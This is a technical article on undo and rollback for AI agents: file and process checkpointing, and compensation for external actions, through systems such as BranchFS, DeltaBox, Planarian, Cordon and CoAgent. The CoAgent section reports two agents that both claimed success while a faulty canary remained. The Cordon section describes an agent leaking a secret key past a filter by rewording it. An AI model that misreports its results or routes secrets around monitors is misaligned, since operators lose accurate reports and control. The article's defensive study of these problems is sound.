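Many agents rely on Git anyway. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands use it to reset the project inside their sandboxes, which leaves the state of running programs inconsistent with the files.

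### An edit, a package and a server

Suppose an agent is working on a web shop and has to add tax to the prices:

1. It changes `server.js` with its editing tool.
2. It runs `npm install` in the shell to add a tax library. This updates two package lists that Git tracks, copies the library into the ignored folder `node_modules`, and leaves another copy in a cache in the home folder.
3. It starts the shop's server in the background.

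The user rejects the change and resets the project with `git reset --hard`, or uses the rewind function in Claude Code.

| What the agent changed | After the Git reset | After the Claude Code rewind |
|---|---|---|
| `server.js` | Old version | Old version |
| The two package lists | Old versions | Still name the new library |
| `node_modules` | Still contains the library | Still contains the library |
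| Cache in the home folder | Still contains the library | Still contains the library |
| Running server | Still adds tax | Still adds tax |

The server loaded its code when it started, so changing the file back doesn't affect the running server. A developer who opens the shop in a browser would still see prices that include tax, even though the code no longer calculates it. The tax would disappear when the server next restarts, perhaps days later.

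Git can delete ignored files with `git clean -fdx`, but it can't return them to an earlier state. The command would delete the new library along with every other installed package, and it might also delete a local password file that Git has no copy of.

Claude Code's rewind does even less than Git in this example. It tracks changes that Claude makes with three editing tools, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Anthropic warns that a rewind can't undo changes made by shell commands, so it can't undo the changes made by `npm install`. This confirms a criticism by Wang and Zheng. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limitation in another coding agent.

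The agents Cline and Hermes each keep a shadow Git repository, which stores versions of the project without changing the developer's own Git history. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cline saves the whole project folder after file changes and shell commands, including files that the project's own Git doesn't track. If the user has enabled checkpoints, Hermes saves the project before file edits and before shell commands that it recognises as destructive. A build script that deletes files could therefore run without a checkpoint if Hermes doesn't recognise the command as destructive. Hermes also leaves out files larger than 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Neither agent's checkpoints include running programs.

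### Six requirements

Wang and Zheng are mainly interested in agents that try several solutions at once and keep one. They list six requirements:

1. Attempts can run side by side without affecting one another.
2. A successful attempt takes effect completely or not at all, and the competing attempts then become invalid.
3. An attempt can split into further attempts.
4. The system captures every file change, including build results and installed packages.
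5. Creating a branch takes less than a millisecond, needs no administrator rights and works on any common file system.
6. When an attempt ends, all its processes end too.

The BranchFS paper compares BranchFS with three existing ways to version files. OverlayFS is the file system that Docker commonly uses for its writable layers. Btrfs and ZFS are file systems with built-in copy-on-write snapshots. Device snapshots copy disk blocks underneath the file system.

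| Feature | OverlayFS | Btrfs and ZFS | Device snapshots | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with different file systems | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allows branches within branches | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can commit a branch to its parent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Invalidates competing branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Needs no administrator rights | No | No | No | Yes |

BranchFS has every feature in the table partly because Wang and Zheng built it to have them. An agent that makes one attempt at a time doesn't need competing branches or a commit to the parent. The runtime can take a Btrfs snapshot before each action and restore it to undo the agent's file changes. Dong and colleagues estimate that taking a snapshot requires 10 to 100 milliseconds. The speed requirement is also stricter than most agents need, since Wang and Zheng say a model takes 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds to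 answer. Their case against Btrfs and ZFS is stronger for agents that make parallel attempts, and for users who can't choose their file system or don't have administrator rights.

### How BranchFS handles three attempts

Suppose three agents try to fix an error in the shop's checkout, each in its own branch. When agent A first changes `cart.js`, BranchFS copies the whole file into A's branch and applies the change there. Agents B and C still read the original. If B deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in B's branch so the original doesn't reappear. To open any other file, BranchFS looks first in the agent's branch, then in the branches above it, and finally in the original folder.

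A's tests pass first, so A commits. BranchFS applies A's deletions to the parent, copies A's changed files there and increases a version counter. B's and C's branches are now out of date, and BranchFS refuses to commit them. In Wang and Zheng's design, the parent is read-only while it has branches, so BranchFS never has to reconcile two sets of changes.

"First commit wins" is simple, but the fastest fix may not be the best one. It may have passed only because the tests were weak. The Python library that comes with BranchFS therefore offers other strategies, such as letting all the agents finish and committing the attempt with the highest score.

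BranchFS can't combine attempts. If A repaired the cart and B repaired the shipping page, the developer can commit only one of the two branches. Git could merge the two repairs, so it remains useful even with BranchFS. Each agent could commit its source code in Git and push it to a repository outside BranchFS before its branch becomes invalid.

### Speed and limits

Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a project with 100 files and 310 for one with 10,000. The number of files hardly matters because BranchFS only creates an empty folder for future changes. The time to commit depends on how much the agent changed:

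| Changed data | Commit | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

At this rate, committing 200 MB of newly installed packages would take about 0.4 seconds, or probably longer if they contain thousands of small files.

BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, which slows reading. In its normal mode, it read a large file at 1,655 MB per second, compared with 8,800 without BranchFS. A mode that gives programs direct access to unchanged files reached 7,236. Writing was slightly faster than without BranchFS, but only because BranchFS doesn't make sure data has reached the disk until the commit. A power cut could therefore destroy an agent's uncommitted work.

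Wang and Zheng call these results preliminary. Each is the median of ten trials on one small computer. The researchers measured speed but did not run agents on BranchFS or interrupt a commit halfway to check that it takes effect either completely or not at all. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes the code, but the code is open source and others can repeat the tests.

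BranchFS covers only the folder it manages. In the web shop, discarding the branch would restore `server.js`, the package lists and `node_modules`, but not the cache in the home folder. If the project contains a symbolic link to a file elsewhere on the computer, an agent that writes through the link changes the real file, and discarding the branch doesn't undo the change. BranchFS also copies whole files, which can take a lot of time and disk space when an agent changes a few bytes of a very large one.

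It would not stop the server either. To meet the sixth requirement, Wang and Zheng propose a new system call, `branch()`, which would start each attempt in its own branch and end all its processes when the attempt ends. Nobody has implemented it yet, but existing Linux features can already do much of this. Control groups can end all of an attempt's processes, and a separate process namespace can also stop one attempt from interfering with another's processes. Wang and Zheng object that a program has to set these up in several steps, and that a process may escape between steps. A single system call would prevent that, but developers who run each attempt in its own container already have most of the protection.

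### Saving a running program

A process checkpoint records the state of a running program so that the program can later continue from the same point. The best-known tool for this on Linux is CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace. It freezes a process and all the processes it has started, then writes their memory, threads, process IDs and lists of open files to disk. To restore them, CRIU creates new processes with the same IDs, reopens the files, puts the memory back and lets the program continue.

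If the web shop's server had been running before the agent changed anything, a CRIU checkpoint could restore its old code and the contents of visitors' carts. Restarting the server would restore only the code. CRIU records which files are open but doesn't save everything on the disk, so the runtime has to take a file snapshot at the same moment.

*Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design* (2025) explains that restoring a process is slow because operating systems have no direct way to load a saved one, so CRIU has to repeat the system calls that originally set it up. According to *TClone* (2026), which describes a system for copying live desktop sessions, this approach suits recovery but has too much overhead for an agent that tries many alternatives.

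Linux can also duplicate a process almost instantly with the system call `fork()`, which uses copy-on-write for memory. But *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) warns that a program with several threads may crash or hang when copied this way. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine avoids the problem by including the machine's kernel, but it also saves a lot of data unrelated to the agent.

Ang and colleagues are developing a faster method, Checkpoint-lite, which shares unchanged data between checkpoints. Their preliminary results are:

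| What they saved | Checkpoint-lite | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 66 ms, whatever their size | 11.21 s for 2 GB, with containers |
| 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 s | 8.84 s, with CRIU and the container program Podman |

The advantage shrinks from about 170-fold to sixfold once memory is included. Ang and colleagues don't describe the test machine, say how often they repeated the measurements, or give restore times.

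### Saving only what changed

DeltaBox takes advantage of how little an agent changes at each step. In the code-repair searches that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox modifies OverlayFS so that it can add or switch layers while programs are running. For memory, it uses `fork()` to keep a frozen copy of the process and CRIU to write a second copy to disk in the background. If the program has several threads, DeltaBox restores it from the CRIU copy instead of the frozen one.

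| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Includes running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | No |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms | Yes |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms | Yes |

The figures for Git, Btrfs and LVM (a Linux system for managing disks) are rough ranges. Dong and colleagues measured the others on recorded searches with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each. E2B spent 41.5% of its running time on saving and restoring, compared with 1–2% for DeltaBox. This overhead matters for a search that repeatedly backtracks, but a user who undoes one mistake a day will hardly notice a half-second delay.

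DeltaBox's file system passed all 61 of its developers' checks, including difficult cases such as files that a program deletes while they are still open. But its checkpoints cover only the files in the project folder, so a package the agent installed system-wide would survive a rollback, as it would with Git.

### When only one side goes back

Each part must be saved correctly, and all the parts must come from the same moment. Ang and colleagues illustrate this with a Python process that has a live database connection.

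Suppose a Python process adds 500 to every customer's balance and records in memory that the job is done. The runtime has a checkpoint of both the process and the database from before the change. If it restores only the database, the balances return to their old values but the process's memory still marks the job as done, so nobody gets the 500. If it restores only the process, the database keeps the new balances and the process adds another 500. Either failure can happen without an error message.

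Copying has the same problem as restoring. If the runtime copies the Python process to try two alternatives but leaves both copies connected to one database, each attempt changes the other's data. Ang and colleagues conclude that a branch must include everything the running session depends on, but copying the entire computer each time would take too many computing resources.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, join existing parts to keep the different sides together. Their runtime runs the agent's commands in a Podman container, saves processes with CRIU and saves files with ZFS. Calls to a database go through a proxy that records how to undo them. To take a checkpoint, the runtime:

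1. waits for running commands and database calls to finish, and holds back new ones;
2. freezes the container;
3. saves the processes and files, and notes the current position in the list of database calls;
4. lets the container continue once all the parts are complete.

For a rollback, it stops the container, undoes the later database calls in reverse order, restores the files and finally restarts the saved processes.

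Before the proxy changes a row, it saves the old values in the same transaction. Planarian's undo therefore restores the actual data, whereas GoEx relies on generated reversals. The proxy rejects any call that it can't make reversible. But the undo works only if nobody else has changed the data in the meantime, because restoring an old balance would erase any later purchase. The proxy also can't undo changes that bypass it, such as those made by a Python process with its own connection, like the one in Ang and colleagues' example.

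Checkpoints after every action added 1% to the running time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for Podman's built-in checkpoints. In 50 database tasks, checkpoints and rollbacks of both sides added 3%. Much of this work takes place while the agent waits for the model. Guo and colleagues measured these times by replaying recorded actions, and they report no separate check that the restored files, memory and database rows match the originals.

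The agent's conversation also has to match the restored state. If a rollback removes a library but the conversation still contains the message "library installed", the agent may try to use the library. Planarian keeps the conversation so that the agent can learn from its failed attempt, and adds a note describing the restored state.

### How complete the restored state is

Wu and colleagues tested five systems on the same 347 tasks, 1,735 runs in total. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for differences that could change the outcome of the task. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the agent's messages and progress but not its files. The table shows the number of runs in which each problem occurred:

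| System | Main contents of a checkpoint | Needed state was missing | Restored parts did not match | Outside conditions had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and progress | 300 | 0 | 99 |
| CrewAI | Messages and progress | 328 | 0 | 0 |
| Hermes | Project files | 254 | 240 | 44 |
| Cline | Project files and task history | 284 | 249 | 0 |
| E2B | All files and memory in the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 55 |

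E2B was the only system that always had the state it needed from inside the sandbox. This is a reason to save files and memory together, although E2B's method is slow. The mismatches in Hermes and Cline came from combining project files from one moment with a conversation from another. Wu and colleagues describe how such a mismatch can be dangerous. An agent removes harmful code from a project, and the project then passes a scan. A rollback brings the harmful code back but keeps the record of the passed scan.

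The systems create checkpoints at different times, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. For E2B, which has no automatic schedule, the researchers saved the sandbox after every tool call. Cline lets users restore files and conversation separately or together, so a user who always restores both may see fewer mismatches. Language models did much of the analysis, although a manual check found 98.7% of the reported problems were real.

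In 1,174 runs, the agent also took a different course after the rollback. A language model can give different answers from exactly the same state, so this is little evidence of the checkpoint's quality. But it means that a user can't rely on the agent to repeat the steps that worked. Crab, another system for saving agent sandboxes, reduces part of this problem. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), it supplies saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

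### Readiness for files and running programs

Git is ready as shipped for undoing changes to source code that the agent commits. Btrfs and ZFS snapshots can undo other file changes and are ready with configuration and connecting code. Saving files and running programs together after each action gets the same grade. E2B offers this as a function that the developer's code has to call, and Planarian does it with unmodified versions of CRIU, Podman and ZFS.

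Searches that restore a full sandbox many times need new software such as DeltaBox. Parallel attempts also need new software if they must commit all their file changes to a shared project without administrator rights. BranchFS is an early tool for this second case, but developers still have to end each attempt's processes another way.

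## Cordon and CoAgent: actions on services that the runtime does not control

A runtime can restore files, processes and database rows by saving their earlier state and writing it back. It cannot do this when an agent sends an email, pays an invoice or books a hotel, because the changed state belongs to someone else. Two systems from June 2026 handle such actions. Cordon holds them until the whole task has passed a check, while CoAgent carries out most of them immediately, after preparing a way to undo them.

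### Why these actions escape rollback

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice into the wrong account. The payment is recorded on the bank's computers, which the runtime can't snapshot. Restoring the agent's sandbox to its state before the payment erases the agent's record of the payment but doesn't return the money, so the agent may pay again.

Commands to a company's own cloud servers cause a similar problem. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a live Kubernetes cluster is a single system that nobody can copy for a trial. An agent repairing the cluster also has to see what each command does before choosing the next, so the runtime can't collect the commands and run them all at the end. Even if the runtime later reverses a command, customers may already have used the faulty service.

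Few research systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct an agent's stored memories or undo half-finished workflows, so systems that can reverse an effect on an outside service are rarer still. Because the survey isn't a census, the 6% is not the share of all agent products with an undo function. Ding and colleagues also note that common agent benchmarks check whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

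### Sagas and a trip that falls through

Businesses had to cancel half-finished jobs across several companies long before agents existed. One method is the saga, the chain of short transactions with compensations that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

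Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. Suppose the flight costs €400 and the hotel €300, and the car company then has no cars left:

| Step | Result | Compensation | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | Booked for €400 | Cancel for a fee of €60 | €340 |
| 2. Hotel | Booked for €300 | Cancel free of charge | €300 |
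| 3. Car | Booking fails | None needed | Nothing to return |

The program cancels the hotel, then the flight. Both compensations work, but the user has paid €60 for a trip that won't take place.

The outcome is worse if the hotel's cancellation service doesn't respond. The program can retry, which is safe if the hotel recognises a repeated cancellation. If the retry fails too, somebody has to phone the hotel. In RAC's published algorithm, a failed compensation appears to end the rollback with an error report to the user. The flight would then stay booked as well, although the program could still have cancelled it. A careful developer would let the remaining compensations run and report only the one that failed.

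A different order would have avoided the fee. Suppose the agent books the car first, the hotel second and the flight last. If no car is available, the agent has nothing to cancel, and if no flight is available, it can cancel the car and hotel for free (assuming the car company charges no fee either). The agent should therefore save the steps that are hardest to undo for last.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes that help with this ordering:

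- Idempotent actions, in their use of the word, change nothing, such as looking up a flight.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite, such as creating a file and deleting it.
- Compensable actions have only an approximate remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or following an email with a correction.
- Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data.

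They prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once an agent has carried out a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is mainly a reminder that a better model can't remove a cancellation fee. The practical advice is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds while the agent is working. Their method goes back only to the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. If the user wants a different hotel, for example, the agent cancels the hotel and keeps the flight. In tests with simulated tools, the method produced results about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

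### Cordon: holding effects back until the commit

Chen and colleagues designed Cordon for harm that isn't apparent from any single action. In their example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that searches the message for the exact key won't find it if the agent encoded or reworded it in the summary.

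Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and handles three kinds of object differently:

- **Results** are whatever a tool returns or the agent derives from it, such as the logs and the summary. Cordon records which result came from which.
- **Local changes** are edits and deletions in the project. Cordon makes them in a separate copy, which the agent can read but other programs can't.
- **Outside effects** are messages, service calls and similar actions. Cordon puts them in an outbox without sending them.

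When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the three together. Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*T* is the transaction, and *C*ₜ stands for the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. Under the formula, the transaction can commit only if it satisfies all of these, the outside effects *E* are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo the local writes *W* and deletions *D*. In the example, the record shows that the summary came from the logs and the Slack message came from the summary. If the rules forbid sending anything derived from a secret to that channel, Cordon cancels the message and discards the note.

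The same method could stop an agent from emailing a customer list to a stranger through a permitted mail provider, which an egress allow-list can't do. This would work only if the rules marked the customer table as sensitive and Cordon's record of where the message came from was complete.

After the commit, Cordon sends the approved effects. Each has an idempotency key, in case the runtime crashes before confirming whether a message went out. Cordon resends such a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the case for somebody to examine. From then on, the message needs compensation like any other.

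#### The evaluation

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent does something harmful, by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects took place. Imitations of the existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

The researchers designed both the tasks and the imitations, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence. Each task tested one defence against one risk, so the 14 doesn't show how well several defences would work together. Only two of the five risks, or 18 of the 45 tasks, involved sending secrets out. The other three were harmful local changes, and none of the five was a mistaken payment or booking.

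The cost in time depends on what happens to risky actions:

| Treatment of risky actions | Average time per task | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | None |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | +22.7% |
| Approve some | 31.12 s | +21.8% |
| Reject all | 23.64 s | −7.5% |

Rejection saves time because the agent stops early, but if the task was legitimate, it is left unfinished. Chen and colleagues also report that Cordon makes tasks about a quarter faster, but this excludes the time a user has to wait for approval. The test used fixed approval policies, so a person who reads each message first may take much longer.

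On harmless tasks, Cordon did not measurably reduce the agent's success rate. The agent solved 90.0% of a sample from τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It solved every task in a sample from Terminal-Bench with and without Cordon.

The rollback test covered only local state, which Cordon restored in about 4 milliseconds. The evaluation didn't test compensating for a message that Cordon had already released. Cordon also protects only against actions that go through it. If a tool can't provide a description of its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records it as a violation. If a shell command needs the network, Cordon sends its traffic through a proxy with an allow-list. Chen and colleagues describe recording this traffic but not holding it until the commit, so a script that contacts a service directly may be able to act before then.

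### CoAgent: preparing the undo before the action

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent for several agents that work on the same live system. In a case they measured, one agent had to repair services running a faulty version, and a second had to create a canary, a trial copy of a service that later receives a small share of the traffic. The second agent copied the faulty version just before the first repaired it. The first had already listed the services to repair, so it missed the new copy. Both agents reported success, and the faulty canary stayed ready for release.

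Databases usually prevent such conflicts with locks or by cancelling one of the transactions. An agent may think for minutes, so a lock blocks others for a long time, and a cancelled agent loses a lot of work. CoAgent instead gives the agents a fixed order before they start and lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that a later one in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether it has to correct anything. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the misplaced one and reapplies the changes in the right order.

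CoAgent can do this because each tool that changes something has three parts. For a tool that deletes a database, they are:

1. **Prepare** saves a copy of the database's structure and rows.
2. **Execute** deletes the database.
3. **Reverse** restores it from the copy.

The saved copy can restore deleted rows, which GoEx's generated reverse calls could not do. But copying a large database before every deletion takes time and storage space. CoAgent also discards the copy when the agent commits, so a user who notices the mistake a day later can't use it to recover the data.

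Some tools, such as those that send external email or make payments, can't have a reverse part. The developer marks them as unrecoverable, and CoAgent runs them only after every agent earlier in the order has committed. After that, no earlier agent can make a change that would require undoing the email or payment.

This delay has a different purpose from Cordon's. CoAgent waits so that other agents can't invalidate the email, but doesn't check whether the email itself is right. If only one agent is working, or the agent is first in the order, an email to the wrong person goes out immediately.

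#### Results with two agents and with an empty toolbox

In the canary case, CoAgent was almost as fast as having no coordination:

| Method | Time | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| Both at once, without coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty canary |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Check at the end and restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

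The second agent received a notification, changed the canary's version with one command and kept the rest of its work.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten such conflicts, five in simulated office software and five on a Kubernetes cluster, with ten trials each. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used about 15% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In five of the 100 trials, the agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly.

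A 5% failure rate is low for an office task but high for work on a bank's servers. CoAgent proves that the final state matches the result of running the agents one at a time in some order, but the proof assumes that agents judge notifications correctly, so it doesn't cover these five trials. The researchers used a cheap model and expect stronger ones to do better. They also chose the conflicts themselves and tested only pairs of agents.

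In a second experiment, CoAgent started without any tools and was given 71 Kubernetes tasks. A separate agent, which could read the cluster but not change it, wrote tools when the working agent needed them. It ended up with 25 tools, 12 of which made changes, and it found a working way to undo each of those 12. The working agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used ordinary shell commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the tools, whose names gave the agent hints about what to check, so the result is better evidence for well-chosen tools than for undo.

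STRATUS (2025), a group of cooperating agents that repair cloud services, undoes any attempted repair that leaves the service worse than before, then tries another. Undo suits configuration changes because there is usually an earlier value to restore, but it can't recover customer requests that failed during the attempt.

### Who decides how to compensate

To undo `book_flight`, a runtime has to call `cancel_flight` with the confirmation number from the booking. SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng presented in 2025, relies on a language model to work this out. According to Perera and colleagues, the model plans the whole task in advance, finds a compensation for each step and writes the code that runs the plan. If something unexpected happens, it makes a new plan.

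RAC controls the recovery procedure instead of leaving it to the model. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, fixed code goes through the log and runs the compensations. The agent then receives a summary of what happened and continues from there.

RAC looks for pairs of actions and compensations first in the developer's settings, then in the tool's description. A toolmaker can add a line such as `"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"` to the tool's Model Context Protocol description, so every developer who uses the tool gets the pair. If neither source lists a pair, RAC asks a model for one.

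#### What the test of RAC compared

Perera and colleagues tested RAC against SagaLLM and against an ordinary agent built with LangGraph, whose prompt explained how to recover. The most relevant tasks involved failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Each agent had three attempts at each task, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Prompted LangGraph agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
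| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In an extra run of the permanent failure without limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning and used 5 million tokens before giving up. It also carried out thousands of unnecessary compensations. These only waste time in a simulation, but an airline would charge a fee for each cancelled ticket.

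The comparison has several weaknesses. SagaLLM's published code didn't run properly, and its developers didn't reply to questions, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves. Three attempts are too few for firm conclusions. For one of the other scheduling tasks, the paper also reports three successes for RAC in one place and one in another.

The group booking is the clearest test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed it in all three attempts, as did the others. Perera and colleagues blame the model's hallucinations. Even with fixed recovery code, recovery evidently still depends on the model if it chooses compensations or decides what to do afterwards.

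The test provides little evidence about whether specifying the pairs in advance helps, because RAC used pairs found by a model unless otherwise stated. The researchers ran a version with hand-set pairs on seven of the scheduling and planning tasks, and it succeeded every time. But the version with model-chosen pairs did about as well on those tasks, and the paper gives no result for the hand-set version on the group booking. The main argument for hand-set pairs is therefore that a developer can check them before anything goes wrong.

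RAC also has a risky default. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless actions, such as printing text on the screen, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would treat it as harmless too. CoAgent's rule is safer because it lets a tool without a reverse run only after a delay. RAC also reverses everything the agent has done, even if a single booking caused the problem.

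### Waiting for answers, other users and extra code

Holding an action back can break a task that needs the result. For example, an agent can't reserve a seat on a flight until the airline has confirmed the booking. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts plain language, proposes a runtime that would skip a call to an outside service and any code that depends on the answer, then continue with the rest of the program. It would ask the user for approval only when nothing else could run. In one data analysis script, this would reduce four approval prompts to one.

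This works for a finished program, where the runtime can trace the dependencies. It helps less with an agent that reads each answer before choosing its next step. The booking then has to be released midway through the task, which splits one transaction into two and makes compensation necessary again. Messages at the end of a task are easier to hold back, since the agent seldom needs a reply to finish.

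Carrying out the action immediately avoids the wait, but other people may act on the change before it is reversed. Suppose an agent mistakenly lowers the price of a €50 chair to €5, and 30 customers order one in the next ten minutes. Reversing the change restores the price, but the shop must still fill the 30 orders at a loss or cancel them. A saga does not prevent this, because each of its steps is visible as soon as it is complete.

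Lyu and colleagues would respond by notifying whoever relied on the earlier value. But CoAgent can only notify agents that work through it, so the 30 customers would learn nothing. A runtime can at least check whether something has changed since the agent's action. Gyawali and colleagues propose using version numbers, so that an undo stops and prompts the user if somebody has since modified the same file. A shop could do the same with its prices, but a price's version number doesn't show whether customers have placed orders. It is better to hold back changes that many people would see at once.

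Both systems also require extra code. Cordon needs a description of what each tool reads, changes and sends, and CoAgent needs three parts for every tool that changes something. Lyu and colleagues argue that an agent can write the tools and that this work soon declines. In their Kubernetes experiment, half of the 25 tools existed after the first 13 of 71 tasks, and writing tools accounted for about a third of the total model cost of $0.64.

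Letting a model write the reverse part brings back some of the uncertainty in GoEx. Unlike in GoEx, the model in CoAgent writes it before the tool's first use, and many later tasks reuse the same version, so a developer has time to test it. For payments and bookings, that test should include a cancellation that fails and one that costs money.

### What services already supply

Developers can build on existing workflow engines, which run business processes with many steps. These engines record completed steps, retry failed ones and run compensations that a developer has written. Their main limitation with agents is that somebody has to define the process beforehand, and Perera and colleagues argue that a developer can't anticipate every path an agent may choose.

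Many services offer functions that make mistakes less expensive:

| Existing function | What it helps with | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Gets past a temporary failure | May repeat an action that had already succeeded |
| Idempotency key | Lets the service recognise a repeated request | Can't correct a request that was wrong the first time |
| Soft deletion | Keeps deleted data for a while, as Railway now does for 48 hours | Doesn't cover changes other than deletions |
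| Dry run | Tests a call without changing anything | Can't undo the real call |

A developer can combine these functions so that an agent does a dry run of a deletion, carries it out with an idempotency key, and still has two days to restore the data. But each function exists only where the provider has built it.

### Undo as part of the service

Gyawali and colleagues propose that providers build undo into their interfaces. Each call would have a "do" stub and an "undo" stub, where a stub is the code through which a program calls a remote service. The provider's developers would write the routine behind both, because they know which of their own records a call changes, whereas a runtime can only infer this from outside the service.

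Each response from the service would also include an undo context, which specifies how to request the undo and what limits apply. Suppose a travel site books a flight that the airline can cancel within 24 hours and a hotel that accepts cancellations for 48 hours. The site combines the two limits and tells the agent that it can undo the whole trip for 24 hours. If the airline keeps part of the fare, the context can also include that. RAC's line in the tool description is a simpler version that names the cancellation tool but not its price or deadline.

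With this information, a runtime could choose between the two approaches for each action. It could make a booking immediately if the agent can cancel it for free until tomorrow, and hold back a booking that can't be cancelled. It could also ask the user to approve a large order before the cancellation deadline passes.

Undo stubs are a proposal that Gyawali and colleagues have not tested with a real provider. The stubs would move the work of writing reverse code from the runtime's developers to the provider, who may see little reason to do it. Some calls would still have no undo. A mail provider could delay each message by five minutes so that the sender has time to withdraw it, but couldn't take back a message that somebody has read.

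### Readiness for outside services

A developer can already put a queue and an approval step in front of the tools that send mail or make payments. If a service has a cancellation call, the developer can write a compensation that uses it and store the confirmation numbers it needs. Both methods are ready with configuration and connecting code, as long as the agent has no other way to contact the service.

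Tracing a secret from a log through a summary to a message and coordinating several agents on one live system both require new software. Cordon and CoAgent are research prototypes for these two tasks. If a service has no way to cancel an action, its provider has to add one, and until then the runtime can only delay the action or forbid it.
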